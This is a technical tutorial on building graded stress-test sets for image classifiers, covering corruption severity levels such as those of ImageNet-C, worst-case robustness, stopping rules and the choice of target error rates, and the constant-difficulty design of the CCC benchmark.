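# Building stress-test sets for image classifiers by increasing distortion strength

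## What a graded stress-test set is

A graded stress-test set is a collection of labelled images that a builder has distorted by known, increasing amounts to measure how an image classifier's accuracy changes. A distortion is any change to an image that should leave its correct label unchanged. Corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, are distortions that do not depend on the model being tested. Adversarial perturbations are distortions that an attacker or tester computes to make a particular model fail, within a stated limit on their size. For both kinds, a numerical setting called the strength controls how much the image changes, and the builder raises it until a stopping condition is met.

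An image classifier is a program, now almost always a trained neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "boat". The image's label is the class that people recorded as correct. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. Top-1 error is the share of images for which this class differs from the label, and accuracy is the share for which they match. With K equally frequent classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/K, called the chance level. Developers usually measure error on a held-out test set of images that come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training.

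### What accuracy on clean images leaves open

As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*, a low error on held-out images guarantees low error only on new images from the same distribution as the test set, meaning the same kinds of picture in the same proportions. Photographs taken in fog or through a dirty lens may fall outside that distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term stress test for an evaluation that probes a model with specifically designed inputs, and they explain why held-out testing cannot replace it. One training procedure can produce many models with practically equal held-out accuracy, and which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. In their experiments, such models performed differently on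 stress tests.

The divergence can be large. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. Three mid-sized transformer models in their results have almost the same accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes: 85.4, 85.5 and 85.6%. Averaged over the distorted images, their accuracies are 36.4, 47.1 and 42.2%. On one distortion, which shifts parts of the picture sideways and offsets the colours, the first model scores 35.8% and the second 62.0%. (The distorted test has only 16 classes, so subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake. The comparison between models stands.)

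However, across many models, clean accuracy often predicts distorted accuracy rather well. Miller and colleagues plotted the two against each other for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. For fog, a straight line fitted 790 models almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.990 (1 would be a perfect fit) after a standard rescaling of both axes. For Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, R² was only 0.44. The usefulness of clean accuracy therefore depends on the distortion and has to be measured for each one. Even a perfect line would not remove the need for measurement, because it has to be fitted to other models tested on the same distorted images. The result does make clean accuracy a baseline. As Kalita and Singh (2026) argue in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, any score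 computed on clean data and meant to predict behaviour on changed data has to do better than clean accuracy does.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Write f for the classifier and (x, y) for an image and its label, drawn from the distribution D of ordinary images. Clean accuracy is then the probability that f(x) = y. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruptions as an average:

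$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

Here C is a set of corruptions, each with a weight that should approximate how often it occurs in practice. One draws a corruption c, applies it to the images, records the classifier's accuracy, and averages over the draws. The average is meant to estimate how often the classifier will be right on images degraded by weather, cameras or compression, rather than by someone trying to make it fail.

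Worst-case robustness concerns an opponent. In its usual form it is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big)$$

where δ is a change added to the pixel values, the double bars measure its size, and ε is the limit. A common measure of size, with p = ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image counts as a success only if no permitted change, however contrived, produces a wrong answer. The question is on what share of images an attacker with complete freedom inside the limit would still fail.

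The formula above follows *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) in placing the attacker's choice inside the average, so that each image gets its own worst perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as the minimum, over δ, of the accuracy on the whole distribution, which read literally allows the attacker only one perturbation for all images. The two versions can give different results. With two photographs and two permitted perturbations, for example, the first perturbation might defeat the model only on the first photograph and the second only on the second. Either perturbation alone would then leave accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who could choose one for each photograph would reduce it to zero.

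A model can classify most noisy copies of a picture correctly and still make an error very close to the clean picture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out the case of a linear classifier, one with a flat boundary between its classes. Suppose it misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its nearest error is then about 0.23 from the clean picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. Ford and colleagues found that trained neural networks come close to this relationship, and they conclude that the two kinds of failure have a common origin. Accuracy under noise and distance to the nearest error are therefore related, but neither measure can replace the other.

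Worst-case figures also need more careful reading, because no one can try every δ. For ImageNet models trained to resist attack, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 50 to 84% and worst-case accuracies of 26 to 64% under distortions limited to 4 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The worst-case accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard battery of attack programs, which can miss errors that exist. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes adversarial testing as a source of upper bounds on robustness and formal verification as a source of lower bounds.

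Some researchers use measures between the two extremes. Robey and colleagues count an image as a failure only if more than a chosen share ρ of random perturbations cause an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses a related quantity, the probability that a random perturbation near an image leaves the prediction unchanged. An unchanged prediction can still be wrong. Kalita and Singh describe models for retinal scans whose wrong answers often stayed the same under mild distortion. Both formulas above count correct answers, so they assume that the original label still holds after the distortion. This assumption, which Ford and colleagues state explicitly, becomes the method's weak point at high distortion strength.

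### The accuracy curve

An accuracy curve plots a model's accuracy at each distortion strength tested, showing changes that a single average would hide. Li and colleagues report that one large vision transformer scored 89.0, 71.9, 35.8, 14.3 and 14.7% at the five levels of a mosaic distortion, which replaces each tile of the picture with a piece of another image of similar colour. The same model scored 99.7, 98.4, 95.1, 90.7 and 56.6% when they varied the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Its accuracy fell most between the second and third levels of the mosaic distortion, but between the fourth and fifth levels of the checkerboard distortion.

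In this invented example, a builder has 1,000 photographs, 100 in each of 10 classes, and adds noise at five levels. The builder sets the strength of each level using the errors of one model, called the reference model.

| Noise level | Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 200 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 260 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 360 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 510 | 51% | 49% |
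| 4 | 690 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 860 | 86% | 14% |

Chance level is 10%, so at level 5 the model does only slightly better than guessing. If all five levels count equally, the average-case robustness is 46.4%. If light noise is much more common where the model will be used, and the weights are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5%, the average is about 64%. The two figures are equally correct because they describe different mixtures of conditions. A reader cannot recover the curve from the average alone. A second model with accuracies of 60, 55, 50, 40 and 27% would also average 46.4%, but it would be clearly worse in light noise and better in heavy noise. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varied image contrast over seven levels and found that the ranking of real models also changed along the scale.

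An image that looks more distorted to a person may be easier for a model, so performance does not have to fall at every step. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which take images and text together, and found that a blur imitating frosted glass hurt performance more at its low setting than at its high one.

### Three ways to end the increase

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for when to stop increasing the distortion strength. The simplest rule is a fixed list of settings. The builder chooses, say, five strengths and releases the set at all of them, regardless of how any model performs on the images. The numbered strengths are the set's severity levels. ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, uses a fixed list. This keeps results comparable over the years because every model is tested on the same images. But the rule does not ensure that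 the last setting has a useful level of difficulty. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C images, leaves out the highest level because the damage often hides the object.

A builder can instead fix the difficulty and let the strength follow from it. The target error rate is the share of wrong answers by the reference model at which the builder stops. If e(s) is that model's error at strength s and τ is the target, the rule is

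$$s^{*} = \min\{\,s : e(s) \ge \tau\,\}$$

so the builder takes the lowest tested strength at which the error reaches the target. In the example, a target of 50% passes over level 1 (26%) and level 2 (36%) and stops at level 3, where the error is 51%. The extra point arises because the builder tested only five strengths. All 1,000 photographs go into the set at level 3, including the 490 that the reference model still classifies correctly.

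Li and colleagues used a version of this rule with a very high target. They tuned each distortion so that at the top level either human observers or a mid-sized vision transformer fell to chance, which is an error of 93.75% with 16 classes. In the ten-class example, chance is an error of 90%, and the builder would need a sixth, stronger level to reach it. A set tuned this way may be less difficult for classifiers other than the reference. The larger transformer mentioned above still had an accuracy of 56.6% on the strongest checkerboard images.

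A third rule sets a separate stopping point for each image. The builder raises the distortion strength on one photograph until the reference model gets it wrong, records that strength as the photograph's failure point, and moves to the next. One photograph may stop at level 1 and another at level 4. This has long been the natural procedure for adversarial perturbations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average, over images, of the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The result is a distance, whereas the other two rules produce an accuracy.

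For adversarial perturbations, the distance from each image to its nearest error determines the model's accuracy at any perturbation limit. Ford and colleagues define worst-case robustness as the share of images whose nearest error is farther away than the limit, ε. This does not quite work for corruptions, because a model may misclassify a photograph at one noise level and classify it correctly at the next. If each photograph goes into the finished set at its own stopping strength, where the reference model misclassified it, that model's error on the set is 100% by construction and no longer measures anything about the model.

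A builder must work in order, first choosing the distortion and the scale for its strength, then the reference model and the target error rate. The next step is to search for the stopping level, which requires calibration images separate from those used for the reported results. The builder then checks that people can still recognise what the pictures show, and finally decides which images to keep.

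## Choosing the distortion and a scale for its strength

The right distortions depend on what the builder wants to learn. A comparison of general-purpose classifiers needs many unlike distortions, because robustness to one may not carry over to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. A check on a system with a particular job needs the conditions of that job. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, chose nine corruptions for software that looks for missing people in drone pictures. The nine imitate floods, wildfires, storms and the dust that follows an earthquake. Smoke, for instance, follows a standard model of light in hazy air,

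$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t)$$

where J is the clean pixel, A is the colour of the light that the haze scatters towards the camera, and t is the share of the scene's own light that gets through. Lowering t thickens the smoke.

A list of distortions can look more varied than it is. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts distortions into twelve groups by where they arise (the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or the transfer of data) and by what they look like, such as noise, blur or a colour shift. The 19 corruption types that come with ImageNet-C leave three of these groups empty: obstruction of the view, faults in data transfer, and effects that exist only in video. A classifier could therefore do well on ImageNet-C without being tested on obstructed views, such as those caused by a leaf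 on the lens.

Each candidate also has to leave the label intact and come in degrees. Turning a picture upside down fails the first condition for handwritten digits, where a 6 becomes a 9, and the second condition everywhere. *VLM-RobustBench* includes seven such on/off changes beside its 42 graded corruptions. The vertical flip cost nine models 10.3 percentage points on average on one set of questions, more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest setting. It is a useful test, but it has no strength to raise and so no stopping level. (Image generators can produce pictures with an adjustable shift, such as more or less snow, which widens the choice.)

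### The construction of ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C was the first large set of this kind for ImageNet classifiers, and later builders still reuse its code. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruption types in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression.

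"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" applied 15 types of corruption at five severity levels to the ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 distorted copies of the validation set. Every photograph appears at all five levels of each corruption, so one can follow the same photograph as the severity increases. Where possible, the corruption also varies between photographs at the same level. For example, each photograph has its own fog cloud. Developers can tune their models on four additional types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) instead of the 15 test types.

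Hendrycks and Dietterich say little about the levels themselves. They used five because corruptions occur at varying intensities, and in an appendix they show impulse noise at all five, describing the range as "negligible to pulverizing". Neither passage gives a rule for choosing the five strengths, such as a target error rate, a measured image property or a test with human viewers. *VLM-RobustBench* calls ImageNet-C's severities calibrated, but Hendrycks and Dietterich describe no calibration in their account of the design. The levels are not equally hard across corruption types. AlexNet, the 2012 network they used as the baseline for their error scores, misclassified 43.5% of the clean images. Its error over the five levels was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise.

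The code contains the settings but no reasons for them. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy, in which each corruption has a list of five constants. Some of them, for pixel values between 0 and 1, are these:

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation, images above 64 pixels | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
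| Gaussian noise: standard deviation, images up to 32 pixels | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brightness: amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| JPEG compression: quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Saturation: multiplier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

The strongest noise for small images is weaker than level 2 for large ones, so "level 5" is meaningful only when the image size is known. The saturation distortion reduces colour at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5. The frosted-glass blur has three settings (the amount of smoothing, how far pixels may move, and how many times the program shuffles them), which do not all increase with each level. From level 1 to level 2, pixels may move farther, but the number of shuffles falls from two to one.

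### Parameters, steps, image statistics and model accuracy

A list of raw parameters is the easiest scale to make, and anyone with the code can reproduce it. But the values can't be compared across distortions. JPEG quality falls as the damage grows, while the standard deviation of noise rises, and there is no way to tell from the values alone whether a quality of 15 is worse than a standard deviation of 0.18.

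Regular spacing helps within one distortion, but the builder has to decide what should be regular. In the table, brightness rises in equal steps of 0.1, while each noise level for large images is about one and a half times the one before. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of both on photographs of everyday scenes, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

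$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and the distorted pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means more damage. From one noise level to the next, PSNR fell by 3.3, 3.2, 2.7 and 2.5 dB, which is fairly even. For brightness it fell by 5.7, 3.1, 2.0 and 1.4 dB, so the first step did four times as much as the last on this measure. A constant ratio suits a setting that multiplies the damage and runs over a wide range.

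Photographers measure light in stops, a constant-ratio scale on which each stop lost halves the exposure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give their low-light levels as losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, the last of which leaves 4.5% of the light. A drone operator can compare these figures with the lighting conditions of a flight. But the scale is too coarse at the top. At 4.47 stops, all three detectors found nobody in either collection of pictures, so that level cannot distinguish between them.

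A third option is to define the levels by a statistic measured on the distorted images. For each corruption, Vinaykumar and Kamasani name a statistic and say whether it must rise or fall as the level increases: average brightness for darkness, edge strength for motion blur, and RMS contrast (the standard deviation of pixel brightness) for smoke, dust and muddy water. Anyone can then check whether level 3 is stronger than level 2. This didn't work for rain, because added streaks raise the edge strength while the accompanying blur lowers it, so they used the number of streaks per million pixels instead. Other statistics estimate how much visual information survives, which relates the scale to human recognition.

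A reference model's error rate can also serve as the scale. The builder sets several target error rates, say 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and calls the strengths that reach them levels 1 to 4. All the distortions are then equally hard for the reference model at each level. However, the model's error rates at these levels are no longer findings, because the builder chose them in advance. And if the error rate falls at some point as the distortion gets stronger, several strengths can match the same target.

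These scales can be used together. Becker and colleagues keep the original level numbers and attach measured values to each. A builder can similarly store the physical setting as the strength and record an image statistic and the reference model's accuracy beside it. Later users can then regroup the images without regenerating them.

### One setting, two photographs

The same parameter value can affect two pictures differently. In YAMLE's copy of the code, the brightness corruption adds a constant to each pixel's brightness, 0.3 at level 3, and caps the result at 1. Neighbouring grey pixels of 0.20 and 0.30 in a dark photograph become 0.50 and 0.60, so the edge between them survives, but pixels of 0.80 and 0.90 in a bright photograph both become 1, and the edge disappears. The same level may therefore hide a white dog on snow and make a black dog on a dark sofa easier to see.

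Fog works the other way. The program adds a cloud pattern F, scaled by a constant c, and then compresses the result according to the brightest value M in the photograph:

$$x' = (x + cF)\,\frac{M}{M+c}$$

At level 3, where c is 2.5, the distortion shrinks the original differences between pixels more in a dark photograph than in a bright one. They keep 29% of their size if the photograph contains a pure white pixel, which makes M equal to 1, but only 14% if its brightest value is 0.4. The differences in the darker photograph were also small to begin with.

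The average over a mixed collection hides both effects. A builder can reveal them by sorting the calibration images into dark, medium and bright thirds and measuring each third separately. The builder can also set the parameter for each image so that all of them reach the same contrast, which suits a test of how much contrast a classifier needs. A fixed parameter is better for imitating a physical condition, despite its unequal effect, because real fog of a given density does not thin out for dark scenes.

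### Why level numbers do not match

Two programs can use the same distortion name and the same five severity levels for different amounts of damage. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C's code with the one in ARNIQA, a system for judging image quality, using both PSNR and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the original and distorted images through the internal features of a neural network, and it rises with the damage.

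| Level | PSNR, ImageNet-C blur | PSNR, ARNIQA blur | LPIPS, ImageNet-C blur | LPIPS, ARNIQA blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 50.0 dB | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 35.6 dB | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 27.4 dB | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 dB | 24.2 dB | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 21.3 dB | 0.544 | 0.491 |

ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the picture practically unchanged, and its level 3 is about as strong as ImageNet-C's level 1. ARNIQA's levels are meant for image-quality research, which needs steps that viewers can tell apart, whereas ImageNet-C's levels have to make classifiers fail. For five of the 24 distortions in the ARNIQA set, including impulse noise and colour shift, PSNR stayed at 50 dB at every level, which is the value for a copy with no measurable difference. Whatever the cause, a model tested on those pictures would have seemed perfectly robust.

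Two distortions can match closely on an image statistic and still differ in how hard they are for a model. At level 3, *AegisBench*'s smoke pictures have an RMS contrast of 0.0475 and its dust pictures 0.0489. On the collection where Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured this contrast, the detector YOLOv11 had a recall (the share of the people present that it finds) of 0.407 in smoke and 0.104 in dust. On another collection, its recall fell from 0.891 on clean pictures to 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Dust was harder than smoke in all 18 comparisons across detectors, collections and levels. The two hazes differ in colour and in how patchy they are, and the dust includes coarse grain, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not separate the effects of these differences.

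Frosted-glass blur in *VLM-RobustBench* shows the same problem within one distortion, because it did less harm at higher settings. It lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models by 7.0 percentage points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one. For the InternVL3.5 models the losses were 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered the two families' accuracy by only 0.3 and 0.6 points. The published settings for the glass blur list only the amount of smoothing. YAMLE's version of the effect smooths the picture, swaps nearby pixels and smooths it again. If the swapping stays the same while the smoothing increases, the second pass may remove the jagged fragments that cause the errors, but this is a guess that nobody has tested on these models.

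*VLM-RobustBench* also reports that accuracy failed to fall steadily as the corruption level rose in 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on one set of questions and in 56.1% on the other. These shares probably overstate the problem. In the first set, which has 869 questions, a single additional correct answer at a higher level, worth 0.12 points, counts as a violation. In the second set, removing the picture altogether lowers accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, so the corruptions have little room to lower it and chance has more influence on the order. The reversal for glass blur is better supported, since it appears in the averages for both sets.

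None of these three studies tested image classification. Becker and colleagues studied object detection, in which a model finds and outlines objects, Vinaykumar and Kamasani studied the detection of people, and the models in *VLM-RobustBench* answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. The blur measurements compare pictures without using a model, so they hold for classification too. The results for haze and glass blur depend on the models and their tasks, so they are a reason to test a classifier on these distortions but not an estimate of how it will perform. The mismatch between distortion types also appears in classification, both in AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C and in the very different accuracy curves that Li and colleagues found for the mosaic and checkerboard distortions.

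### Checking that the scale is in order

The check needs calibration images from every class, including dark and bright ones, and a measure of damage m that rises with the distortion. LPIPS is one choice, and the negative of PSNR is another. The builder distorts every image at every level, computes the measure for image i at level k, and calculates two things for each pair of neighbouring levels:

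$$\bar m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{i,k} \qquad\qquad v_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,m_{i,k+1} \le m_{i,k}\,\big]$$

The average on the left should rise with every level. The quantity on the right is the share of images that the higher level damages no more than the lower one. Suppose four images have damage values of 3, 4, 5 and 8 at level 1 and 6, 7, 9 and 6 at level 2. The average rises from 5 to 7, as it should, but the fourth image is less damaged at level 2, so v is 25%. A few such images do little harm in a set that reports one accuracy per level. They matter a great deal if the builder wants a failure point for each image, because level 2 is not the stronger level for the fourth image.

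Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked the averages on 20 images and state that single images can be out of order. Twenty images are too few to check the order image by image, because even if none of 20 randomly chosen images is out of order, the true share in the collection could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 300 images and none out of order, the limit drops to about 1%.

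One measure is not enough, because each can misjudge some distortions. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so it gives a poor score to a small sideways shift that a person would hardly notice. In the measurements by Becker and colleagues, the levels of ImageNet-C's glass blur are out of order by PSNR but in order by LPIPS. The levels of saturation and elastic deformation are out of order by both, for reasons visible in the code. Saturation drains colour at levels 1 and 2 but adds it from level 3 on. Elastic deformation moves three anchor points by up to 10% of the image's width at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but by only 2% from level 3 on. When both measures put the levels out of order, the builder should look at the pictures and then change the scale. Saturation would be split into two distortions, one for draining colour and one for adding it. A distortion with several settings is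 easier to keep in order if only one of them changes.

The builder measures the reference model's accuracy only after setting the levels, and reports it without using it to adjust them. If accuracy rises from one level to the next although the images are measurably more distorted, that is a finding about the model. Renumbering the levels so that accuracy always falls would hide this finding and tie the scale to a single model.

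### Making the set reproducible

Most corruptions have random elements, such as the noise pattern, the direction of the blur or the shape of the fog. YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code does not set a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, so two people who run it get different images unless they set a seed themselves. *VLM-RobustBench* derives the seed from the image's position in the list. This works as long as the list stays the same, but deleting one image changes the seed of every image after it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use a hash, a function that always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. Its input is the image's identifier, the name of the corruption, the level and one number for the whole set, so changing the list does not affect the remaining images.

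If the seed includes the level, each level gets a new noise pattern or blur direction, and an image can be easier at level 3 than at a lower level just because of the random draw. If the builder leaves the level out, the same pattern returns at every level, only stronger, and fewer images become easier as the level rises. However, one unlucky draw, such as a dense patch of fog over the object, then affects the photograph at every level. The shared pattern is the better choice for finding failure points, but a shared seed does not always produce one. Shot noise may use a different number of random values at each setting, so the builder should check that the patterns match.

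Image size has to be fixed before the strength. In YAMLE's copy, level 5 noise is 0.18 for a 64-pixel image and 0.38 for a 65-pixel image. Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also halves any independent noise already added, which turns level 5 into roughly level 3. The effect of blur also depends on the size of the object. The strongest motion blur in *AegisBench* is 100 pixels long in pictures 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels long in pictures 640 pixels wide. Most people in both collections fall into the same size class, between 32 and 96 pixels, but recall was at most 0.003 in the large pictures and between 0.329 and 0.478 in the small ones. A builder should therefore resize and crop before distorting, and report the typical object size along with the blur length.

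Saving the images can add another distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files and point out that an image with Gaussian noise is therefore also slightly compressed. A lossless format avoids this but needs more storage space. If the builder uses JPEG, the clean images should go through the same resizing and compression. Otherwise, the step from clean to level 1 will include the effect of the file format.

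The builder can publish the distorted images or the code that generates them. In the ImageNet-C project's instructions, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the developers strongly prefer stored files to corruptions computed in memory, so that evaluation stays deterministic and consistent. TorchUncertainty's source code for loading ImageNet-C lists a checksum for the archives, a short code that changes if a file does. Vinaykumar and Kamasani instead publish their program and seeds, so they don't have to redistribute other people's photographs, and they report that the files come out identical on any machine. A later version of an image library could still alter the images without anyone noticing. If the builder also publishes the library versions and a checksum for every generated image, the next user can detect such a change before testing a model.

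## Choosing the reference model and the target error rate

A target error rate means little without a reference model, because the same distorted images can be very hard for one model and fairly easy for another. The builder therefore chooses the two together, based on what the set is for.

### What the target is for

A set for comparing models has to give accuracies in the middle of the range. If every model classifies almost all the images correctly, or almost none, only a handful of images can show a difference between them. The best accuracy for comparison is about 50% with many classes and about 58% with ten. These figures apply to the models being compared. If those models are all stronger than the reference model, the reference will score lower at the same distortion strengths, so the builder has to set a higher target error rate for it.

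A set on which today's best model already scores 80% will also soon stop distinguishing between newer, better models. A higher target error rate leaves more room to measure improvement. Li and colleagues set the target at chance level in LAION-C, but a set that hard can't distinguish between models that are no better than the reference.

Some builders mainly want the distortions to be equally hard, so that they can compare a model's results on fog and on noise. For this purpose, the exact target error rate matters less than whether every distortion can reach it, so a moderate target that even the mildest distortion can reach is safer. On ImageNet-C, for example, AlexNet made far more errors under impulse noise than under added brightness. A target of 90% would suit the noise, but to reach it with brightness, the builder might have to brighten the photographs beyond recognition.

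A stated requirement already sets the target error rate. Suppose a buyer accepts an error rate of at most 5% in fog with a visibility of 200 metres. The builder can fix the fog at 200 metres and check the error rate, or thicken the fog until the error rate first exceeds 5% and report the visibility at that point. In the second case, the system under test is its own reference model, and the result is a distortion strength instead of an accuracy. A target of 50% would be useless here, because the system would exceed the 5% limit well before it was wrong half the time.

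### The accuracy that separates similar models best

The figure of 50% follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model's chance p of a correct answer depends on its ability θ and on the difficulty b of the distorted images through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve whose steepness is a:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Raising the distortion strength raises b. A second model whose ability is greater by a small amount Δ scores higher by about a·p(1−p)·Δ, which is the slope of the curve times Δ. This difference is the signal. The sampling error of one accuracy measured on n images is the square root of p(1−p)/n, and for the difference between two models tested on separate samples it is √2 times as large. Dividing the signal by this error gives

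$$\frac{a\,p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}} = a\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\;\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is largest at p = 0.5. Take 1,000 images and an advantage aΔ of 0.2. If the first model scores 50%, the second scores 55.0%, and the difference is 2.2 times its standard error. At a milder strength where the first model scores 90%, the second scores 91.7%, and the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error. Builders normally give both models the same images, which makes the error of the difference smaller. The optimum stays at 50% as long as the error shrinks by a similar factor at every accuracy.

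Guessing changes the result when there are few classes. If the model recognises a share p of the images and guesses the rest with a success rate of c, its accuracy is P = c + (1−c)p. Lucky guesses add sampling error without adding signal, and they do so mostly at low accuracy. The ratio is now proportional to

$$(P-c)\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P}}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2P² − P − c = 0, so the best accuracy is

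$$P^{*} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+8c}}{4}$$

With ten classes, c is 0.1 and the best accuracy, P*, is 58.5%, so the target error rate is 41.5%. P* is 80.9% with two classes, 55.6% with 16, and 50.1% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Both curves come from item response theory, the branch of statistics that describes how people of different ability answer exam questions of different difficulty. Psychometricians call the curve that allows for guessing the three-parameter logistic model. They define the information in a question as the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1−P), so the accuracy that maximises the ratio also maximises the information.

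The next table gives the ratio as a percentage of its best value.

| Accuracy of the compared models | No guessing | Chance level of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 65 |
| 80% | 80 | 86 |
| 70% | 92 | 96 |
| 58.5% | 99 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 98 |
| 30% | 92 | 75 |
| 20% | 80 | 49 |
| 10% | 60 | 0 |

The ratio changes little near its peak. With ten classes, choosing an accuracy of 50% instead of 58.5% lowers it by only 2%, so the builder doesn't need to tune the target to the exact percentage point. A target too close to chance does more harm. At 20% accuracy the ratio has fallen by half, and because it grows with the square root of the number of images, the builder would need about four times as many to make up for it.

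### How CCC holds the difficulty constant

Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) is a large test built around a target for one reference model. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) started from the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C and interpolated the settings of the five original levels to get 21 strengths, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Each image receives two corruptions, one after the other, so the test can change gradually from fog to noise, for example, by weakening one and strengthening the other.

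To do this at constant difficulty, they had to know how hard every combination was. They took 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, distorted all of them with every combination, and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The order of the two corruptions matters, since noise on a blurred picture differs from a blurred picture of noise. There are therefore 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, each with 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of strengths:

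$$210 \times 441 \times 5{,}000 = 463{,}050{,}000$$

This agrees with the "more than 463 million" distorted images that Press and colleagues report. About 41 million of them are repeats, because a pair with one strength at zero is just a single corruption, a pair with both at zero is a clean picture, and the same cases recur in many pairs. A builder with less computing power could measure each repeated case only once.

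The measurements for one pair form a grid, and a transition is a path through it. The path starts with the first corruption alone. Each step either lowers the first corruption by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25, and the path ends when the first has reached zero. In this invented grid with only three strengths, the entries are the reference model's accuracies in per cent, and the target is 50%:

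| | Noise 0 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 2 | 50 | 38 | 22 |
| Fog 1 | 66 | 53 | 36 |
| Fog 0 | 80 | 67 | 49 |

The path starts at fog 2 without noise, where the accuracy is 50%. Less fog would raise it to 66%, and more noise would lower it to 38%. Since 38% is closer to the target, the next step adds noise. Repeating this procedure gives accuracies of 50, 38, 53, 36 and 49%. CCC uses much finer steps of 0.25, so its accuracy should swing less.

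In the main text, Press and colleagues describe this step-by-step choice. The pseudocode in their appendix uses a different criterion and picks the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target. In the invented grid, that path is 50, 66, 53, 36 and 49%. Its average of 50.8% is closer to the target than the 45.2% of the first path, but its accuracies lie farther from 50% on the way, by 6.8 points on average instead of 6.0. An average can hide a path that is too easy at first and too hard later. A builder who wants constant difficulty should minimise the average distance from the target,

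$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big|a_t-\tau_a\big|$$

where L is the number of points on the path, a_t is the accuracy at point t, and τ_a is the target accuracy.

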